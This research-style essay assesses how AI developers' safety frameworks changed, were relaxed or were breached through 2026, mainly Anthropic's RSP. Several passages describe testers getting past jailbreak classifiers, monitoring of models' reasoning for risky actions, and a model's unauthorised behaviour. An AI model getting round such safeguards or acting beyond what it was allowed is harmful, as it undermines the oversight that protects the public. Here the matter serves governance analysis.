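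Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls, a bug bounty and several security measures, and promised that they would remain at least as robust as they were. But it removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without ever setting a formal threshold. Williams and Freund could find no explanation for the removals.

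In the terms Downs and colleagues use for treaties, Anthropic kept its shallow commitments and gave up its deep ones, with the ASL-3 safeguards as a partial exception. Those safeguards were a deep commitment in 2023, when Anthropic had not yet built them. The company did the work and, apart from the dispute over insiders, seems to have delivered what it promised. A grader who looked only at the 2026 rewrite would miss this.

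### Was the pause ever unconditional?

Anthropic first wrote its escape clause as an exception for emergencies, then widened it in October 2024 to cover cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. By 2026 it no longer needed the clause, because its commitments to demanding safeguards were already conditional on what competitors did.

People still disagree about how firm the commitment to pause was before that. Karnofsky refers to "implied" commitments to pause, and a 2023 description of the ASL system gives that word some support. The description, quoted by a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, which is still a requirement. Another commenter, on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the RSP, unlike any vague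 promises not to advance AI capabilities, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

Karnofsky's claim that the policy had always flagged this possibility is hard to reconcile with Williams and Freund's reading. They found that the first version mentioned competitors only in relation to an extreme emergency. By their account, the general condition was added thirteen months later, in a footnote. In its summary of that later version, Anthropic said it was maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

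The pause commitment was close to unconditional for its first thirteen months, apart from Anthropic's power to amend the policy. After that it was conditional, but the condition appeared only in a footnote that the summary did not mention. A grader working from the main text in 2025 would have overestimated p. The rewrite at least ended that confusion by putting the condition in the policy's introduction.

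### The threshold that Anthropic met in November 2026

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic said that it might soon meet the RSP's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, a determination that would probably have placed much heavier demands on the company under the old policy. It had filed a prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026, and it made the statement in an amendment on 2 November. It based this on internal measurements and its expectations for its next models, and added that no current model had crossed the threshold, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

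The next version, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 10 November. In a passage that Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The amendment also removed the sentence about current models. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only the RSP would have missed the change.

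To see what the determination means, it helps to follow the wording of the threshold.

| Version | What counts as meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025), lower threshold | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| 2.1 and 2.2, higher threshold | A model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which Anthropic took to mean two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
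| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects twice the progress it would expect without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same two routes, but Anthropic also compares the pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI |

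"Effective scaling" combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

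The April rewording mattered a good deal for the November determination, although Anthropic described it as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. Under the February wording, Anthropic had to find that a model could produce the acceleration. From April, it was enough to "observe or expect" a doubled pace, whichever models were responsible. On 9 November, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Under the February wording, that judgment could have settled the question until there was a stronger model. The rewording therefore made it easier to declare early that the threshold had been met, which is an improvement because much of the evidence about the pace of research arrives after the research is done.

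The rewording also made the threshold harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can try to measure AI progress between 2018 and 2024, but Anthropic has to estimate, largely from its own data, what progress would be without help from AI. The addition in version 3.4 partly fixes this by using a pace the company has observed.

The measured acceleration was already close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures, according to Zinner. In the 81-fold example, that would be about a 76-fold gain. But most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, because the increase also had to come substantially from AI. The same caution applies to METR's finding, reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic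 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, since a company can speed up in a year for many reasons.

#### What the old text would have required

If version 2.2 had still been in force, Anthropic would very probably have had to produce the written case about misaligned models, because in February it had already found it hard to rule out the lower threshold for Opus 4.6.

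The higher threshold is closest to what Anthropic says it met. On the usual reading, a model that reached it needed protection from state-level theft. Since October 2024, Anthropic had also had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still used the test of whether a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away". Anthropic would have struggled to show this for Mythos 5.2, since it called its own assessment uncertain. Without a convincing case, it would have needed security that no company is known to have, and would have had to pause, rewrite the policy or use the escape clause.

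Anthropic could have had a good argument for using the escape clause if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The old text therefore might not have stopped Anthropic, but the company would have had to choose publicly between stopping and explaining why it was entitled to continue.

#### What the current text requires

The current policy lists projects for Anthropic to continue, including the security research and "eyes on everything", a state in which Anthropic logs all critical AI development activity and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by staff and AI systems. Anthropic must also test Claude's behaviour systematically and publish Risk Reports on its progress, with at least one outside reviewer. The list also included the goal of outdoing its bug bounty, which Anthropic had completed in October, before it declared the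 threshold met.

The determination may have a further effect, because Anthropic uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. The appendix's rules about competitors apply to such models, including ones the company will "imminently develop". If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would have to delay. That evidence would be hard to find in a close race, and Anthropic told investors only that it was "evaluating the implications". At the end of November it delayed its next model by six weeks to work on security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but it presented the delay as a choice.

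In the 2 November filing, Anthropic said it was considering another revision of the RSP to keep the development of frontier models under human control. It also said it does not intend to let Claude design and improve such models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. A firm commitment on that point would be stricter than anything in the current policy about automated research.

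#### What nobody can compare

The old policy and the current one use different tests, and no outsider can fully translate one into the other. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 were about the ability of a particular model, so a forecast about future models would not have triggered any safeguard by itself. Anthropic's November answer was about its overall pace and doesn't show whether a model it already had would have crossed the old threshold.

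No one can say exactly what ASL-4 would have required, because Anthropic never finished defining it. The evidence for the forecast is also mostly private. Zinner notes that METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

Anthropic's November determination led to a list of projects, most of them already under way. Anthropic might have judged the same evidence differently if the result had been a halt, and it gave this possibility as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. The determination is therefore weak evidence that the old policy would have produced a pause in November 2026, even if the facts about its models had been identical.

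### Learning or retreat?

Anthropic presents its revisions as lessons from experience and has given at least a respectable reason for nearly all the important ones. A grader can test each reason by asking whether Anthropic would have made the same change if keeping the commitment had required no sacrifice.

Anthropic relaxed its ASL-4 promise mostly because it had learned that numbered levels were a poor design, and partly for convenience. Sorting every danger into levels was clumsy, since a model can be dangerous in biology and harmless in other areas, so Anthropic would have had reason to drop the levels however easy they were to keep. But that explains only why it stopped defining whole levels in advance. It could still have promised to write the next threshold, and tests for signs that a model was approaching it, before training each new generation of models. That would have taken some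 staff time and perhaps limited Anthropic's freedom later, and the flaw in numbered levels was no reason to avoid it.

The insider footnote does worse, because if protecting the weights from skilled employees had been easy, Anthropic would have had no reason to exclude them from the commitment eight days before a release. Its analysis of the threat may still be correct, since the difficulty of a safeguard can lead a company to discover that the safeguard is unnecessary. But when difficulty prompts the discovery, outsiders should want more evidence than a paragraph in a changelog.

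The 2026 rewrite contains both learning and retreat, and the two can be told apart. Anthropic found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, so it now asks developers for an argument that the risk is low. That change reflects learning, and it would make sense even if safeguards were easy to implement. Anthropic could have bound itself to the new form, but it turned the strictest demands into recommendations. This was a retreat, because Anthropic had not found those demands unnecessary. It still believes, and tells the rest of the industry, that the most capable models need protection against states, but it had concluded that the burden of providing that protection alone was too great.

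Even that conclusion was only partly new. METR had written about reckless competitors in 2023, and so had Anthropic. The new part was Anthropic's expectation that competitors and lawmakers would not follow in time. Karnofsky makes a serious case for that expectation, and it may be sound, but it was still a forecast. Anthropic described a world in which careless developers race ahead while a responsible one pauses, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the pause commitment before it was tested, so its record contains no direct evidence of what it would have done when the pause fell due. A grader can still infer that a company that withdrew the commitment in February, partly to avoid a pause it saw coming, would probably not have paused in November.

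## Commitments relaxed, missed or made conditional at other developers

Anthropic's record might only show how one unusually open company behaves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI have explained their revisions less fully, so a grader has fewer cases to examine. But those cases include a numerical promise and several clear deadlines, which are easier to check than a threshold.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

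In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The promise was expensive, because AI companies compete for computing power more than for almost anything else. But OpenAI's leaders could keep it without any scientific advance, simply by allocating the chips.

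In May 2024 the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that the total it received never came close to 20%. *The New Yorker* later put the share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary.

According to Quartz, one source complained that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. A share of 1–2% looks too low even if it meant 5% a year. But the percentages may be shares of different totals, since OpenAI promised a share of what it had in mid-2023. If its total had doubled by early 2024, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, close to 5%.

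In a 2024 letter, OpenAI said it had promised the computing power to AI safety. If that covers safety work by any team, OpenAI could count a great deal towards the 20%, and nobody outside the company could check the total.

If Fortune's sources are right, this was a breach, and probably the most serious at any of these companies. OpenAI never announced that it was changing the promise, so outsiders kept believing in it until the team broke up. The case is also a problem for the view that developers should promise only what they can achieve, because OpenAI could have achieved this. It fits Karnofsky's other test better, which is whether the company will still be glad it made the commitment when it has to do the work.

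### Missed dates

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many of the leading developers signed a set of voluntary commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how they carried them out.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when they signed, so the first promise required no new work from them. Meta had to write one, and published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft that month and promised a final version within three months. The final version was dated 20 August, a little over three months late, and xAI doesn't seem to have explained the delay. The French developer Mistral also signed, but had no public framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

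Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 and published the safety documentation some weeks later. It called the release experimental and treated the documentation as due with the full release. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for documenting each model, so whether the accusation holds depends on how people interpret the promise's purpose. If it was meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks before millions of people could use it, Google published the documentation too late.

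None of these commitments was demanding. A company the size of Google can write a safety report without delaying anything important, and xAI only had to finish a document it had already drafted. A company can still miss an easy commitment if it sees little value in keeping it and expects to lose little by being late.

### Pause commitments, before and after

The Seoul signatories also made the much harder promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. The outcome of that promise depends on each company's framework.

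Under the May 2024 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, if tests flagged a model before its safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols to ensure that no model reached a dangerous level unprotected. The second option made this softer than Anthropic's commitment to pause. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, describes how the company applies safeguards but contains no equivalent promise. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the company had effectively voided its pause commitments.

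Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to find the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that has reached a threshold. But for misuse risks, it asks for safeguards only before external release, and can keep developing the model without them.

Some of its thresholds changed as well. In 2024 the first threshold for AI research covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The 2026 version covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development and has substantially sped up progress. The company therefore has to see the acceleration before the threshold applies, and it no longer gives a number for it. Anthropic made the opposite change that same month, when it allowed itself to declare its threshold met on the basis of a forecast. However, a model should now reach Google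 DeepMind's threshold for fully automated research sooner, because that threshold applies when AI costs about as much as human researchers. In 2024 it applied only when AI cost a fraction as much.

Meta's changes are harder to classify. In its first framework, Meta (2025) labelled its top level of risk "Stop development" and the level below it "Do not release". In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced these labels with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw this as backsliding on a pause commitment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous".

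The rules changed less than the labels did:

| | Meta in February 2025 | Meta in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a model at the top level | It would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Developing it further could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, or releasing it would uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Further development | Pause to investigate, then stop until Meta has identified adequate safeguards | Continue only once Meta has implemented and tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate |
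| Access to a top-level model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control over AI |

Meta's new condition for continuing is arguably stricter, because a company can identify a safeguard long before it has one that works. More models are also likely to meet the new test for the top level. But Meta dropped the automatic pause for an investigation and the firm limit on who could use the model. Elsewhere, the new framework describes the condition more vaguely, as risks being "within acceptable levels". A grader who relied on the labels would grade Meta too harshly.

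In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risk categories in its framework because it thought persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked whether a model could persuade people, and its highest level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reason unconvincing. He accepted that society would have to deal with many of the dangers of persuasion, but not that this excused OpenAI from doing its part. Anthropic also decided to leave persuasion out of its commitments, but OpenAI was withdrawing a commitment it had already made.

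### When safeguards depend on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also gained an escape clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. According to the Future of Life Institute, the change must not increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presented the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as bringing a sharper focus and stronger requirements.

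Google DeepMind words its commitments more loosely. It may judge its protections for model weights adequate if they match or exceed those other developers use for similar models. When it assesses the risk of misuse, it may also take into account that a competitor's model is just as capable and less well protected. It doesn't promise to announce when it relies on either comparison. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends protection roughly strong enough to keep out a state, but says the whole field would have to adopt this, much as Anthropic does in its recommendations for the industry.

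xAI's way out doesn't require a careless competitor. Its framework includes numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, which are rare in this field. But xAI also argues that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark shows. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found nothing linking a missed threshold to a decision about release, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

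There is a respectable argument for clauses that tie a company's safeguards to those of its competitors. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model gives it most readily, so one company's strict filter achieves little if an equally capable model has none. But if several companies reason this way, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them, which is the collective weakening that worries Stelling and colleagues. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and their safeguards score 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. The first may drop to just above 3 if it only has to stay ahead of the worst, and the second may drop to 3 if it only has to match the worst.

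OpenAI's condition about overall risk should slow such a decline in safeguards but may not stop it. Each reduction can look harmless when a less safe model is already available, even if the public would be much safer had nobody made one.

The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. A model that escapes human control is dangerous however many careless competitors there are. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it lists competitors' models among the factors it may consider when judging misuse, but not when judging misaligned models and automated research. Its rule for protecting weights, however, allows the comparison in both cases.

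Meta removed a less obvious dependence on competitors, perhaps without intending to. Its 2025 framework covered only disasters that nobody could cause "with existing tools and resources", and reserved the top level for a model that would uniquely enable one. Once a competitor had released a similar model, Meta could have argued that its own was no longer unique. Under the 2026 framework, Meta compares what a model makes possible with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a competitor's release no longer reduces the range of dangers covered. This part of the framework doesn't fit well with the claim by one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that all the developers relax their rules when competitors don't apply similar ones.

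The Seoul promise to stop had no stated exception for careless competitors. It let companies set their thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and a company could claim that these include competitors' behaviour, though a reader in 2024 would hardly have expected that interpretation.

No company is publicly known to have used one of these clauses, and OpenAI may be the first to be seriously tempted. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical. At High, the level at issue in The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model. At Critical, it must have them during development, even if it never releases the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model.

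Later that month Fortune reported that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI also shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Neither decision proves that OpenAI kept its commitment about Critical models, because a company can stop work for other reasons, and few outsiders can check whether its safeguards during development were good enough.

### What other developers did after Anthropic's rewrite

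Critics of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite expected other developers to use it as an excuse to lower their own commitments. Its defenders hoped that more realistic commitments would be easier for others to copy. By the summer, both sides could cite some evidence.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. It concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided commitments to pause unilaterally. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios reported the finding under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

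But much of this weakening came before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic widened its escape clause in October 2024. By February 2025, Google DeepMind had wording that made commitments conditional on other developers, and OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If developers were copying one another, Anthropic was following as much as leading by 2026, although its rewrite went further than OpenAI's clause.

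The two companies that revised their frameworks soon afterwards both strengthened some commitments. Meta published its new framework about six weeks after the rewrite. It added loss of control and promised a preparedness report with each major release, including the test results and its reasons for going ahead. It also promised to assess the risks from models it uses internally and to give the authorities summaries where appropriate. These reports and assessments resemble Anthropic's Risk Reports, though Meta doesn't have to publish its assessments of internal use.

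Google DeepMind followed ten days later, adding thresholds for significant but not severe harm so that it starts managing some risks earlier. It also raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse, with measures against dishonest staff and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, judges the update a meaningful improvement but criticises the company for not naming who can block a release and not committing to outside review at any particular point. The update was the first version the company published without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a short note about the new thresholds to a blog post from the previous September.

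OpenAI and xAI had not revised their main frameworks by June 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

It is hard to credit or blame Anthropic for any of this. Meta had probably begun earlier, since six weeks is a short time to rewrite a long policy in response to a competitor. California's law had taken effect in January and the European Union's deadlines were approaching, which gave every developer a reason to describe its process more fully. Such laws would explain more reports and clearer procedures. A new promise to pause would need another explanation, but no developer made one.

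The companies' leaders began to speak more favorably about pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, they would stop only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None specified what would start or end a pause. The other leading companies had therefore reached roughly the same position as Anthropic, whether or not its example influenced them.

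### Did demanding commitments fail more often?

Sorted by how they ended, the main cases look like this:

| How it ended | Commitment | Demanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Meta publishes a framework by February 2025 | No |
| Not in force before August 2026, outcome unclear since | OpenAI has safeguards during development for Critical models | Yes |
| Relaxed, apparently before it was due | Google DeepMind holds back a model, or adds protocols, if safeguards are late | Yes |
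| Partly relaxed and partly strengthened, apparently before it was due | Meta stops development at its top level of risk | Yes |
| Relaxed, apparently before it was due | OpenAI tracks persuasion | Partly |
| Escape clause used | No publicly known case | – |
| Probably breached | OpenAI gives 20% of its computing power to controlling superhuman AI | Yes, in cost |
| Breached, then delivered about three months late | xAI publishes its final framework by May 2025 | No |
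| Breached, and still missing in June 2026 | Mistral publishes a framework by February 2025 | No |
| Disputed, delivered some weeks late | Google is open about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |

None of the four clearly demanding commitments has a clean record. But only one of the four easy ones was met on time, or two if Google's reading of the Seoul text is right. That difference is too small to mean much with so few cases. The sample is also skewed, because journalists and watchdogs write about broken promises and rarely about a report that came out on schedule. If it included every routine promise these companies kept, the easy commitments would probably have a much better record.

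The commitments differ more clearly in how they failed. xAI and Google met easy commitments late, and probably gained very little from the delay. Google DeepMind and Meta changed demanding ones in new versions of their frameworks, apparently before having to act on them. OpenAI's computing pledge is the exception, perhaps because it began to cost money at once. A company may have years to rewrite what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, whereas OpenAI's team was asking for chips within months.

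A grader who counted only breaches would therefore find that easy commitments fail more often than hard ones, with two clear breaches of easy commitments and one probable breach of a hard one. If the grader also counted relaxed commitments, hard ones would fail more often. The failures of easy commitments also weaken the case for assuming that Birch has a nine in ten chance of keeping its promises just because they are easy. Meta and xAI both had a document to publish in the first half of 2025, and only Meta published on time, so the grader needs to consider the company as well as how hard the commitment is to keep.

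## Whether commitments change what developers do

The argument that a broken promise can have positive value depends largely on the useful work it prompted while it was in force. Anthropic's preparation for ASL-3 is the best-documented example, and Karnofsky, who advised on it inside the company, has given the fullest account of how it came about.

### What Anthropic built for ASL-3

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that making a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long period, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks and accepted that a user might still extract an isolated, widely available fact.

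Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block the dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that might be legitimate but touched on the same subjects, then generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, though Karnofsky describes the aim as keeping novices from getting help with chemical weapons too. He says researchers prioritised this work largely because the RSP put pressure on them to make the models hard to jailbreak.

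Besides building a good classifier, staff had to connect it to the systems that serve customers, keep it cheap to run, and update it whenever those systems changed. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to run the same checks. Karnofsky thinks that without a declared goal, only some of these people would have made the work a priority, and the result would have been weak because so many things had to go right. The officer in charge of the RSP met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate the work.

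For security, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, a thief who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about half an hour to copy them. At a megabyte per second, the theft takes 23 days, which gives the company far longer to notice. Anthropic also controlled which software staff could run on their computers and began requiring two people to authorise certain actions. Karnofsky adds that the standard led the company to build its security capacity faster.

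After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next leading model whether or not that model had crossed the threshold that required protection, partly because the company expected to need practice. It also published a report on how the new safeguards met the standard, and Karnofsky says the company learned where its biggest weaknesses were by writing it. When someone later proposed loosening a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

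In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky attributes most of the old policy's effect to everyone in the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. He doesn't think staff ever sacrificed everything else to meet it, even though missing it could in theory have stopped training. If he is right, Anthropic could have got most of the benefit from a public goal without threatening a pause. But he was defending a rewrite that removed that threat, so he had an incentive to conclude that it had mattered little.

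### Checking an insider's account

Karnofsky's praise for the ASL-3 work suits his theory that achievable goals motivate people and unachievable ones don't, so it may not be more trustworthy just because it favours the policy he replaced. He does say he is unsure whether making the models hard to jailbreak deserved all the energy it got.

Outsiders have at least tested whether the safeguards work. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka estimated that someone could get past the defences of almost any model with about ten hours of effort, which would barely deter anyone serious about building a weapon, so he found it strange to count the classifiers as a success. Another commenter objected that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's safeguards did not cover at the time.

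The testers behind that example agreed they had missed the restriction. But they said they had later spent roughly 40 person-hours finding a general method that got past the biological filters too. They also said their report had led to a fix. Habryka acknowledged that nobody had published an easy universal jailbreak. The universal jailbreak produced by the UK's AI Security Institute had taken many months.

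The classifiers are a real obstacle, but a skilled team could get past an earlier version with about one person-week of work. A novice would presumably need longer and would risk attracting attention with each failed attempt.

These tests can't show whether Anthropic would have built the classifiers anyway. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in its own framework. Two developers with written thresholds took similar steps within about a month of each other, but they also faced the same danger and the same prospect of a scandal, so either might have acted without a threshold. Comparing them with an equally capable developer that had never published a threshold would be more informative.

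### Why ASL-4 prompted less work

ASL-3 is mostly evidence about what a kept commitment can do. ASL-4 is more relevant to the value of an unkept one (R in the expected-value model), because Anthropic dropped its commitment to that level of security before it fell due. But the evidence on ASL-4 is much thinner, mainly Karnofsky's recollection that the urgency of the ASL-3 work was gone.

Habryka, by contrast, recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the company was on track to meet its goal of security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it fell short. He thought this absurd and expected Anthropic to change the requirement before it would pause. If he remembers correctly, some staff may have felt little urgency because they were too confident, while others, like Karnofsky, thought the goal was out of reach.

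The lack of progress may have had other causes. Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4, so staff could not turn it into a list of tasks as they had with ASL-3. Karnofsky had also been pushing to replace the policy since February 2025, three months before the company activated ASL-3, and staff had less reason to work hard towards a requirement that one of the company's main advisers wanted to remove. Either could have slowed the work even if state-proof security had been achievable.

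The ASL-4 promise may still have done some good. Limits on outbound data would slow theft by a foreign state as well as by ordinary criminals, though Anthropic introduced them to meet ASL-3. By April 2026, Anthropic also had research projects under way on extreme security, which addressed a problem that the old policy had set. But Anthropic launched those projects under the new policy, with more specific goals. This fits Karnofsky's view better than the view that a strict promise is useful even if nobody expects to meet it.

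### What developers held back in 2026

Developers give up more by delaying a model than by preparing safeguards, so delays are a harder test of whether commitments affect what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models or slowed their training in 2026.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, and decided not to make it generally available because its abilities had increased so much. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the company as saying that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Two months earlier, Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from the policy's list of dangers, and Mythos was its strongest model at cyberattacks.

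The restriction lasted until June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* says the company then released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked the relevant blocks, and only a few trusted partners could use it. Karnofsky had hoped that the skills Anthropic developed for ASL-3 would help it defend later models, and this may have happened with Fable 5.

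Anthropic may have been less careful about a much easier requirement in the policy. When it released a significantly more capable model, it had to publish a discussion of how that model changed its assessment of the risks. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that it missed the deadline. If so, Anthropic was late with a required document even though it gave up sales voluntarily.

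OpenAI's slowdown is the clearest case of a company acting on a written commitment. On 7 August, the day after concluding that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI paused whatever internal work on the model didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and alert staff to risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

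Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, the Hugging Face incident in July. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

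The two reasons are hard to separate, but the order of events suggests that the framework was not the only cause. Axios also reported that earlier in the week of the Astra finding, OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. The incident had therefore already led OpenAI to slow down. The framework probably affected how quickly the company responded to Astra, because staff had a published definition of the danger and a rule for responding to it. It also gave the company a reason to tell the public within a day.

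The delay to Astra was short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) was already describing its launch on 11 September, five weeks after the warning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meanwhile begun to rewrite the framework. This need not be a retreat, since OpenAI said it needed a broader approach that built on the existing one.

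On 28 September, OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. No published threshold clearly required the delay. The closest thing to one was OpenAI's August statement that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI had made that promise only six weeks earlier and had not said what evidence would be enough.

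Anthropic's delay in November resembles the pause commitment it dropped in February. The company decided that training its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had, so it postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. But it applied an internal standard, and it presented both this delay and its pause on general releases as voluntary. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which is another pause commitment but has no threshold or test.

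| What the developer held back | How long | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general access to Mythos-class models | April to June, when a version with extra safeguards came out | No |
| OpenAI: some work on Astra, and some reinforcement learning | Two weeks for the main training pause, longer for the largest run | Partly |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From late September | Not clearly |
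| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No, according to Amodei |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | From November, until safety measures catch up | No, according to Amodei |

### Was Karnofsky's prediction right?

Karnofsky's February prediction would be wrong if a company slowed down alone, by a significant amount, and because of its safety policy. OpenAI's August slowdown comes closest. The company acted alone and at least partly because of its framework, so whether the slowdown refutes the prediction depends on whether a two-week pause and a delayed training run are significant. Anthropic's November delay was longer, but no policy required it. The prediction has probably held as worded, but the broader claim that companies would not accept costly delays on their own was wrong within a year.

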